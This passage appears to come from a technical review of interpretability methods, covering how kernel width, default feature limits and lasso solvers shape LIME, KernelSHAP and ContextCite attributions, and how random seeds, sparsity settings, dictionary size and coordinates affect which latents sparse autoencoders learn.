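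Visani and colleagues instead tune the kernel width. The user sets a target for the surrogate's fit, such as an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.9, and the software searches for the largest width that meets it. Larger widths give more stable coefficients but a poorer local fit. In their model of death risk, built from data on 14,407 people, one more year of age added 3.56 points for one person and 0.79 for another. The two explanations used different widths, so part of the gap may come from the size of the neighbourhood. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation package, neighbourhoods of different sizes can even lead to opposite explanations. The width therefore helps define what is being explained, and a researcher should decide how local the explanation needs to be before looking at the scores.

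### Where sparsity is only a setting

KernelSHAP is a weighted regression that estimates *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. With KernelSHAP's sample weights, least squares over all possible masks gives exactly these values. This result does not assume additivity or sparsity.

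The SHAP software adds sparsity by default. According to its documentation, the default for feature selection since version 0.47.0 is "num_features(10)", which keeps ten features chosen by a lasso-based method. The earlier default selected features by an information criterion if the samples covered less than 20% of all possible masks, and otherwise used every feature. Upgrading the package can therefore change an explanation even when the model and data stay the same.

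Suppose a model has 20 features that each raise its output by 0.05, for a total of 1, so every Shapley value is 0.05. The default setting keeps only ten features, and because the values must add up to the total, those ten average 0.1. The other ten get zero, and since all 20 are equally important, sampling noise or the solver determines which ones. A reader would conclude that half the inputs have no effect. Setting the number of features to 20 removes the problem.

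For text and tables, LIME also keeps ten features unless the user asks for a different number, so the number of features in an explanation is not evidence about the model. It selects the features with a ridge penalty of 0.01, then refits them with a penalty of 1. If the user asks for six or fewer, it instead selects features by adding them one at a time without a penalty.

### Lasso for training examples and context passages

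In *Datamodels*, Ilyas and colleagues used lasso for the regressions on training examples. They trained about 300,000 networks on random halves of the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. This gives about six equations per unknown, so the solution is unique without sparsity. But the outputs are noisy, because networks trained on the same images from different random seeds give different outputs. The argument against penalties in *OptiLIME* therefore doesn't apply to datamodels.

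The fit assumes that the contributions of training images add up, at least among subsets of about the chosen size. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by predicting outputs for unseen subsets, and by removing the highest-scoring images and retraining. These are good tests of the predictions and the top-ranked images, but they provide weaker evidence about the many images that lasso sets to zero, since a fit that gave many images tiny nonzero weights could predict about as well.

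*ContextCite* depends more on sparsity and has stronger evidence for it in the count of influential sentences described earlier. Its lasso also assumes that sentence effects add up on the log-odds scale. Lasso can recover a sentence's score almost exactly from 32 ablations if it is the only one of 98 that matters, but will usually fail if 20 matter about equally. When it fails, the short list it returns will look just as convincing.

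### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose two passages in a prompt both contain the answer to a question. The log-odds of the answer are 4 when both passages are present and 0 when both are missing. A researcher runs eight ablations that remove whole documents. Both passages are in the same document, which is kept in four ablations and removed in the other four. Any two regression coefficients for the passages that sum to 4 then fit the results perfectly.

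With a penalty of 1, the sum of squared errors plus the ridge penalty has a single minimum at (1.6, 1.6). Lasso only determines the sum of the coefficients, which is 3.75. It has the same loss for (3.75, 0), (0, 3.75) and every split between them, so the solver decides:

| Fit | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Lasso, coordinate descent | 3.75 | 0 |
| Lasso, coordinate descent, columns swapped | 0 | 3.75 |
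| Lasso, proximal gradient | 1.875 | 1.875 |

*Coordinate descent* optimizes one coefficient at a time. Starting from zero, it gives all the credit to the first passage, and making the second coefficient nonzero then no longer lowers the loss. Scikit-learn uses this method for lasso by default and goes through the columns in order. *Proximal gradient* updates both coefficients together and splits the credit equally. A claim that the model relied on the first passage and ignored the second would therefore depend on the order of the columns.

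Independent masks resolve this tie but reveal another problem. Suppose the passages are fully redundant, so that either one alone keeps the log-odds at 4. If all four combinations of present and absent are equally common, least squares gives each passage a coefficient of 2 and lasso with a small penalty gives both slightly less, so the choice of solver no longer matters. The surrogate has an R² of 0.67 and correctly predicts that removing both passages lowers the log-odds by 4, but it also predicts a drop of 2 for removing only one, when the true drop is zero.

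Redundancy also weakens the test of sparsity in *ContextCite*. Removing either of two redundant passages alone would not change the answer, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues' count would include neither. A low count can mean that few sentences matter or that the context repeats itself. Removing the highest-scoring sentences together would help distinguish these cases.

With few ablations, unrelated sentences can also appear partly redundant by chance. Of the 4,753 pairs that 98 sentences form, on average about one will have both sentences present or both absent in at least 26 of 32 random ablations. Lasso can easily assign the effect of one sentence in such a pair to the other.

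### Surrogates with interactions

Adding a product term lets the regression handle redundant passages. If A and B equal 1 when their passages are present and 0 when they are absent, then 4A + 4B − 4AB reproduces all four outputs exactly. But 98 sentences would require 4,753 product terms for pairs and 152,096 for triples, so a surrogate with interactions needs stronger assumptions than an additive one.

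ProxySPEX (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the interactions are sparse and hierarchical, where hierarchical means that the parts of an important interaction usually have important effects too. It fits gradient-boosted decision trees to a language model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the largest interactions from the trees. Butler and colleagues reported that ProxySPEX reconstructed outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score every piece separately. It also needed a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, an earlier method that assumed only sparsity.

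Better predictions from a tree-based surrogate are evidence that interactions matter, but weaker evidence that they are hierarchical, because trees tend to produce a hierarchy. Suppose A and B are 1 when their passages are present and 0 when they are missing. A branch that applies when both are missing corresponds to (1 − A)(1 − B) = 1 − A − B + AB, which contains both single effects and the interaction. Trees can also miss an interaction that has no single effects. If the output changes only when exactly one of two passages is present, neither passage has an effect on average, so no first split improves the predictions. A researcher claiming that a model's interactions are hierarchical should find the same pattern with a surrogate that doesn't use trees.

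### Checks to run

The easiest check is to replace the network with a known linear function. The researcher picks a coefficient for every piece, computes the outputs from the masks and runs the rest of the code unchanged. For an image with 20 segments, LIME's default settings should return about 99% of each coefficient. With Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, the returned coefficients would usually be less than a millionth of the true values. Giving 20 features equal coefficients would likewise reveal KernelSHAP's limit of ten features.

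Passing this test doesn't guarantee sensible scores for other functions. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, apart from sampling noise, LIME's coefficients for tabular data are proportional to the function's own coefficients when the function is linear, and are zero for features the function doesn't use. They also show that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models based on decision trees. Garreau and Mardaoui tested LIME on a function that equals 1 if every pixel of a shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape covered p segments, each segment's coefficient was about 1/2^(p−1). For four segments this is 0.125, although removing any one of them from the original image lowers the output from 1 to 0. The coefficient is small because most of the altered copies that LIME fits already lack at least one of the other three segments, so the output is 0 with or without the fourth.

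The researcher should then repeat the fit with new random masks and with twice as many. If all the coefficients grow together with more samples, the penalty is shrinking them. Random scatter in the coefficients should fall by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of samples doubles. Reporting the *effective sample size* also helps. This is the squared sum of the sample weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 masked copies of a 20-segment image, it is about 880 with LIME's default distance and about 1 with Euclidean distance.

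The researcher should sweep the penalty from zero, or close to it, to well above the default, and compare each λ to S. If the ranking changes over a range where predictions are about equally good, the data don't determine the ranking. For lasso, the researcher should also shuffle the columns and try a second solver. If credit moves between two passages when their columns change places, the explanation should report the two as a group.

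Finally, the surrogate has to predict the network's outputs better than a constant does on masks not used in the fit. These masks should match the claim. Random masks that remove half the pieces suit a claim about an average effect over many combinations. For a claim that the model needed a particular passage, the test should remove only that passage from the full context, then remove it together with any passages that repeat it.

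## Training a sparse dictionary and comparing random seeds

Unlike ridge regression, SAE training is not guaranteed to have a single best solution. Even with the same data, architecture and penalty, it can produce many different dictionaries, depending partly on the random seed that sets the starting weights.

### Why training ends in different places

If an SAE has two latents, one pointing east and one pointing north, swapping their indices gives another SAE with the same loss. Averaging the weights of these two SAEs gives two identical latents pointing north-east, which can reconstruct only points on a single line. If the loss were convex, the average of two equally good solutions could not be worse than either. The SAE loss is therefore not convex, and gradient descent can stop at different minima depending on where it starts.

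The order of the latents doesn't matter, but the low points of the loss may also differ in their dictionary directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that gives some reason to hope they don't. It applies to activations that are exact combinations of at most k dictionary directions. If different combinations always give different activations and the data cover enough combinations, any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly are the same, apart from order and scale.

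Real SAEs are far from these conditions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 that left about 11% of the variance unexplained. With their 16,384 latents and k = 64, the theorem as stated would also require so many training examples that the number has more than 360 digits. The theorem also describes perfect solutions, but training can get stuck at an imperfect one.

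### Matching latents between two runs

Researchers compare two dictionaries using the *cosine similarity* between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The simplest method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several latents can share a partner. The *Hungarian algorithm* instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If one run learned two near-copies of a direction that the other run learned once, nearest-neighbour matching pairs both copies with that direction, but one-to-one matching leaves one copy with an unrelated partner. Such cases seem to be rare, since the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98% when Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods.

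A pair usually counts as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46°. Matched directions may therefore still differ considerably, but chance can't explain the match, because random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For a given direction in 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.15.

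Each latent also has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and researchers have to decide which to compare. If latents from two runs have matching decoder directions, they add the same direction to the reconstruction. They may still activate on different inputs, because activation depends on the encoder.

Some papers report an average similarity instead of a share of matches. Song and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over one-to-one pairs of latents and got 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. An average of 0.80 could mean that every latent is roughly reproducible, or that 80% are perfectly reproducible and the rest aren't at all. Their results are closer to the second case, with 83% of the pairs above 0.58 and a long tail below. They also picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is near the best they could achieve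 and probably higher than the average for a typical SAE.

### How much two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. The paper counts a latent as *shared* if one-to-one matching on the encoder directions and on the decoder directions pairs it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times. By this strict definition, only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

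They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no shared counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, which a single percentage for the whole dictionary doesn't show.

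A latent with a good description isn't necessarily reproducible. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its best partner in the other run had an average cosine of only 0.10 with it and was active on fragments of words.

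Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with a larger k. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, but extra training helped less and less. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of their latents almost never reappeared. The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries had less overlap. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the share that almost never reappeared fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

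Results also conflict on which sparsity rule, the subject of the next section, makes SAEs more consistent across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and Gerasimov and colleagues agree. This fits an earlier result in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), where ordinary L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 learned similar latents from different seeds. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent. Part of the difference may come from *dead latents*, which never activate, because the number of dead latents varies between papers and only some papers count them.

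### One seed for every layer

Paulo and Belrose also raise a problem with comparisons between layers. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents in neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on many layers of its Gemma 2 models. Many latents had a close counterpart one layer later. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, and they think the matches probably depend on this. If so, the matches are weaker evidence that the network carries the same features forward.

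If the dictionaries for every layer are the same size and use the same seed, latent number 5,000 starts in the same direction at every layer. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. Two training runs with the same start and similar data can easily learn similar latents, even where both would have learned other latents from a different start.

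Some of the matches are probably real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most GPT-2 latents with a counterpart in the next layer also reappeared when the SAE for their own layer was trained with other seeds. If training finds a latent from almost any initialization, that latent can appear in two layers even when their SAEs don't share a seed. Anyone using Gemma Scope to make such a claim could retrain the SAE for one of the layers with a new seed and count how many matches remain.

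### What unstable latents describe

To estimate how reproducible each latent is, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again with the same data order. For every latent in one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. This *reappearance probability* averaged about 0.75. Around half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and the paper calls these stable. Another 8% to 10%, which it calls unstable, reappeared in at most 5%.

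Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable or unstable latents from the code and measured how much worse the reconstruction became, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on that reconstruction. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage. This is good evidence about the average effect on ordinary text, but weak evidence about rare topics, where a latent could matter a lot on a few inputs and still hardly change the average.

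Descriptions of unstable latents also contained the word "substring" more often than descriptions of stable ones (39% versus 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%). Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tro", whereas stable ones more often respond to constructions such as "no longer".

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are often different descriptions of the same part of activation space. A plane is enough to show the idea. Let the activations in it spread evenly in all directions. Codes can't be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to cover the plane. One run might learn directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both rebuild every point exactly from at most two latents. The point one unit out at 0° is one unit of the first run's 0° latent, or one unit each of the second run's 60°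 and 300° latents:

| Run | Directions | Code for the point at 0° | Best cosine with the other run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0°, 120°, 240° | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| B | 60°, 180°, 300° | (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

The two dictionaries describe the same plane equally well, but no latent in one has a match at 0.7 in the other. The data determine the plane but not the directions within it, so a researcher who names the 0° latent will not find a match for it in run B.

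The example also shows that the threshold can accept accidental matches. If run B had turned by 40° instead of 60°, every latent would have had a match with a cosine of 0.77, even though the data would still give no reason to prefer either dictionary. About three quarters of random turns would pass the threshold. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked whether real matches are accidental in this way in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared the activations of matched latents on the same text in Pythia-70M and found a median correlation of 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best partner. Most matches therefore seem to be genuine counterparts.

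Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with 80 ordinary directions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Latents that only rotated within the plane would reappear more often, because directions that cover a plane match at least half of it at the 0.7 threshold. Many of the learned latents probably also pointed partly out of the plane.

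The evidence for GPT-2 itself is suggestive. The main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also captured much of the unstable latents in other runs, and a classifier trained to recognize unstable decoder directions in one run worked about as well on another. But these subspaces are fairly large, with an effective dimension of 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable latents. A random 475-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 62% of a vector's squared length, so overlap alone is a weak test. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't show that every unstable latent arises this way.

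### Why 42% and 75% are not comparable

The average reappearance probability is also the expected share of latents that have a match in one other run. The two papers therefore seem to give 42% and 75% for the same quantity, but they measured it differently on different activations:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Feedforward output, sixth block | Residual stream, layer 7 |
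| Latents | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 1 billion |
| Matching | One-to-one | Nearest neighbour |
| Directions compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Matched in another run | 42% | 75% |

The encoder requirement could account for much of the gap. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports both kinds of measure for the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of the latents had a decoder match at 0.7, but only 1.7% were shared by Paulo and Belrose's definition. The gap won't be this large everywhere, since encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs.

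It would also be wrong to compare the 35% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run with the 8% to 10% that Gerasimov and colleagues call unstable. A latent that reappears in 20% of runs has a 17% chance of appearing in none of the other eight, so some of the 35% would probably reappear in more runs. Measuring both sets of SAEs with both definitions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the networks rather than the definitions.

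### A weight penalty that makes runs agree

Jedryszek and Crook tried to make SAEs more reproducible with tied starting weights, unit-norm decoders and an L2 (ridge) penalty on the weights. Tied starting weights give each latent the same encoder and decoder direction at the start of training, but the two can diverge as training proceeds. Unit-norm decoders keep every decoder column at length one, so the L2 penalty can shrink only the encoder.

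On the digit images, the ingredients worked best together. The table compares three seeds, and the last column uses Paulo and Belrose's strict definition.

| Start and decoder | L2 penalty | Decoder match at 0.7 | Shared, among live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | No | 3.6% | 0% |
| Untied | Yes | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Tied, unit norm | No | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Tied, unit norm | Yes | 42.9% | 22.5% |

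They then trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, all with tied initialization and unit-norm decoders. Adding the penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%, but it also left most of the dictionary dead. At k = 40, only 1,699 latents (about 10%) stayed live.

The TopK rule plausibly causes the deaths. A latent outside the k largest gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so unless an extra loss revives it, only the penalty changes its encoder. The encoder shrinks, which makes the latent even less likely to be among the k largest. With Adam, which scales up small gradients, the shrinkage can be fast even when the penalty is tiny.

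The penalty increased the number of reproducible latents, but most of the rise in the percentage came from the roughly tenfold drop in the number of live latents. Under 2% of 16,384 is fewer than 330 shared latents, and 35% of 1,699 is about 590, so the number of shared latents rose by a factor of at least 1.8. Those 590 latents are equivalent to less than 4% of the original dictionary.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn similar features, but they did not train such an SAE. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more gives this some support. It would take little compute to train unpenalized SAEs with 1,699 latents from several seeds and compare their overlap and reconstruction error with those of the penalized SAEs.

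Their unpenalized SAEs were also unusually unstable, with fewer than 10% of latents having a decoder match. When Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 3 of the same network with 8,192 latents and k = 64, 64% of latents had a decoder match in both of two other runs. Training length may partly explain the difference. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. The penalty might add much less to an SAE that was already reproducible.

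The evidence that the surviving latents are more useful is mixed. Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M with 300 latents from each SAE, using three prompts per latent. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it, but the 13.0% excludes 115 penalized latents that had no valid description. Counting them as failures would give 8.0%, which is too close to 6.3% to rule out chance.

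With a different constraint, runs may agree more without losing most of the dictionary. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be 1, the value it must have if a single latent rebuilds an activation perfectly. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, SAEs trained this way agreed more across seeds than ordinary ones, had almost no dead latents and rebuilt activations better. Keeping the encoder and decoder tied throughout training also reduced the number of dead latents but made the reconstruction worse.

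### Agreement from a shared bias

Every constraint of this kind limits which dictionaries training can produce, so it should increase agreement somewhat whether or not it suits the network. In the plane example, suppose every run starts with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. The error is zero from the beginning, so training changes nothing and all runs agree perfectly, even though the data don't favour these directions over any others. A program that ignores the data and always returns the same dictionary also has perfect seed stability.

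Fel and colleagues proposed the *archetypal SAE* in 2025 as a more stable method. It builds each dictionary direction as a weighted average of representative activations. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) noticed that all the runs started with the same decoder, made from cluster centres of the data. Using Pythia-160M, they separated the effect of this shared start from the effect of the archetypal constraint. The distance between runs is one minus the average cosine similarity of matched latents.

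| SAE | Starting decoder | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Random | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary TopK | Same cluster centres | 0.112 | 91.4% |

Ordinary SAEs were more consistent than archetypal SAEs once their runs also shared a starting point. When runs started from different random decoders, the distance between them fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens for archetypal SAEs, and to about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs. The archetypal constraint therefore slowed the runs' convergence toward each other in this setting, and the reported stability came largely from the shared start. Brzozowski and Chung tested one language model and one class of images, with the original settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

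They also found that cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement. Activations often share a large average component, and directions that include it look alike whatever else they contain. The mean cosine similarity among the cluster centres for Pythia-160M fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after they subtracted the average activation.

A dictionary can also be accurate without being reproducible. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on synthetic data that had only 80 true directions. The best matches to the true directions had an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77 because each run used the extra latents differently. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs only to preserve the network's output, not to reconstruct its activations. These SAEs needed fewer active latents to preserve the network's performance, but different seeds gave quite different dictionaries.

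Comparing random seeds is therefore best treated as a test that can reveal dependence on the starting point. Agreement between runs is informative only if they could have disagreed, and even then all the runs share the same architecture, loss and data.

### Reporting stability for each latent

Since latents in one dictionary range from almost always reproducible to almost never, a paper that interprets particular latents should report the stability of those latents. The following procedure does this for one published SAE:

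1. Train several more SAEs with the same settings and new random starting weights. Change the order of the training data too, or say that it stayed the same. The four studies by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov, Song and Lim all kept it fixed, which Lim and colleagues think makes runs easier to match. If the starting weights come from the data, as cluster centres do, include runs that start randomly.
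2. For each latent, find its best decoder match in every other run. Record how many runs have a match at 0.7, and repeat the count at a lower and a higher threshold.
3. For each match, also record the cosine between the encoder directions and the correlation between the two latents' activations on held-out text. A decoder match with uncorrelated activations should not count as the same latent.
4. Compute the same similarities for random dictionaries of equal size, as *PhysSAE* (2026) does for SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations. Subtract the average activation first if the directions include it.
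5. Report the share of stable latents among all latents and among live ones, the number of live latents, and the reconstruction error. Without these, a smaller dictionary can look like a more reliable one.
6. If a latent has no match, test whether the other runs cover its direction with a small group of latents. Compare the result with random groups of the same size. If the group does much better, the claim should be about the subspace.

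The number of extra runs limits how reliably a researcher can claim a latent reappears. At 95% confidence, a latent that reappears in two out of two extra runs could still have a reappearance probability as low as 22%. Reappearing in nine out of nine raises that lower bound to 72%, and reaching 95% takes 59 out of 59. Nine extra runs are practical for small SAEs. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung report about 13 minutes per run on one H100 graphics processor for SAEs trained on 50 million tokens.

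When retraining is impractical, statistics from a single run can give a rough indication of which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six such statistics, including how often a latent is active and how close its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary are. Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.87 on Pythia-70M. Closeness to neighbours was the best single predictor, at 0.82, and latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M reached 0.77 on GPT-2 after they rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads, but only 0.41, worse than guessing, without rescaling. Such a score can help decide which latents to check first, but a claim about a particular latent still needs the extra runs.

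## Choosing a dictionary's sparsity rule, coordinates and optimizer

The number of active latents, dictionary size, coordinate system and optimizer can each change which latents an SAE learns. Unlike random seeds, which are interchangeable, some options for these settings may suit the network better than others, and reconstruction error is often a poor guide to which ones do.

### Too few active latents

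An SAE's *L0* is the average number of latents active on an input. TopK sets it directly through k, and an L1 penalty sets it indirectly through λ. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an L0 below the true number of active features produces the wrong dictionary. This challenges the common practice of plotting reconstruction error against L0 and treating the two as a trade-off in which any fairly low L0 is acceptable.

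For example, suppose feature A points east and feature B points north. Most inputs contain neither, and the rest are split equally between A alone, B alone and both. An SAE with two latents and k = 1 can use only one latent per input. If its latents match the features, it has no error on A alone or B alone and a squared error of 1 on inputs with both. Tilting the B latent by 32° towards A lowers the error on inputs with both to 0.10 and raises the error on B alone to 0.28. The total falls from 1 to about 0.38, so minimizing the error tilts the latent. With k = 2, the correct latents have no error. The tilted latent can't reconstruct B alone exactly, because the A latent would need a negative activation, which the SAE doesn't allow.

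The B latent tilts towards A because A is unusually common when B is present, and it would tilt away if A were unusually rare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found both effects in synthetic data with five features, two of them active on average. They started the SAE at the correct dictionary with its L0 set to 1.8, and training moved the SAE away from that dictionary.

In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. A plot of error against L0 would therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct dictionary. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents stayed correct.

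The path to the final L0 also affects which features an SAE learns. When training started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11, the SAE learned the correct features. When it started at 2 and moved up to 11, many latents stayed wrong, even though the final loss function was the same. If k changes during training, the paper should therefore report the schedule.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether there is one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when latents mix in the same features. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, with 32,768 latents, this measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200. Barez and colleagues describe a lower range, 32 to 150, as common for k.

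The two measures agree, which is decent evidence that many published SAEs use too few latents, but the exact number is much less certain. Some of the cosine curves were nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, did better at high L0 than SAEs with one common rule.

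Two SAEs can have the same k and reconstruction error but differ a lot in how easy their latents are to interpret. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, added a penalty to TopK SAEs that pushes the activations outside the k largest towards zero. They trained SAEs on three image models and scored each latent's interpretability by the similarity of the images that activate it. For one model at k = 32, the penalty raised the average score from 0.189 to 0.290 and left the share of variance explained at 66%. They chose the penalty strength to maximize this score, but the score improved over a broad range of strengths.

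### Latents that split and merge

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. It usually did if the latent's decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. By this threshold, 657 latents in the 1,536-latent SAE were new compared with the 768-latent SAE, including one that was active on "make sure". The lack of a latent for a concept in a small SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept.

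The other latents mostly covered the same information in a different way. Some had split from a broader latent. An earlier study that Leask and colleagues cite found that a latent for base64 text (data written as characters) became three latents in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded text.

Latents can also merge. A small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE might have room for nine latents, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The L1 penalty is also lower with the merged latent, as in the earlier example of east, north and north-east. Training for sparsity therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

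Leask and colleagues looked for such merged latents by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

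This is good evidence that many latents in large SAEs have meaningful parts. It is weaker evidence that the network uses those parts, because the second SAE is also a sparse dictionary whose size and L0 the researchers chose. The second SAE also left 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained. The GPT-2 SAEs had an average L0 of 35 to 44, so some of the mixing may come from a low L0 instead of a large dictionary. Training each size at several values of L0 would separate the two effects.

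Reconstruction error doesn't identify a correct dictionary size either, since it fell with every doubling, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. That is sensible for steering or classification, but it doesn't help a researcher count the concepts in a network, because the count will largely reflect the dictionary's size.

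Claims about a whole set of latents may depend less on the sparsity penalty than claims about individual latents. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose latents are quadratic functions of the activation. When they changed only the sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15% to 50%, while the spaces spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% for similar levels of sparsity.

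### The same information in different coordinates

Squared error depends on the units of the activations. The last matrix of a language model, the *readout*, turns the final activation into *logits*, one score for each possible next token. Suppose the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. An error along the first direction then adds 10,000 times as much to the squared logit error as an equal error along the second. An SAE trained on the logits can almost ignore the second direction, even though undoing the scaling would recover the original activations exactly.

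Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, used planted factors to test how much this matters. They drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions, built each example from two of them, and trained TopK SAEs on the data before or after scaling it. *Recovery* is the average cosine between the planted and learned directions after matching them one-to-one.

In their main experiment, they planted the factors before scaling the data. With a ratio of 100 between the largest and smallest scale factors, SAEs trained on the scaled data had a recovery of 0.506. Removing the scaling raised recovery to 0.913. At a ratio of 3, recovery on the scaled data was still 0.855, so mild scaling did little harm.

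But removing the scaling helped only because the factors came from the unscaled space. A second experiment, with less data and shorter training, also planted factors in the scaled space:

| Where the factors were planted | Recovery without scaling | Recovery with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled space | 0.836 | 0.503 |
| Scaled space | 0.482 | 0.836 |

The two values of 0.836 must match because the SAE receives the same inputs in both cases. Sixteen random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.5 on this measure, so the SAEs in the wrong coordinates may have recovered little of the planted structure.

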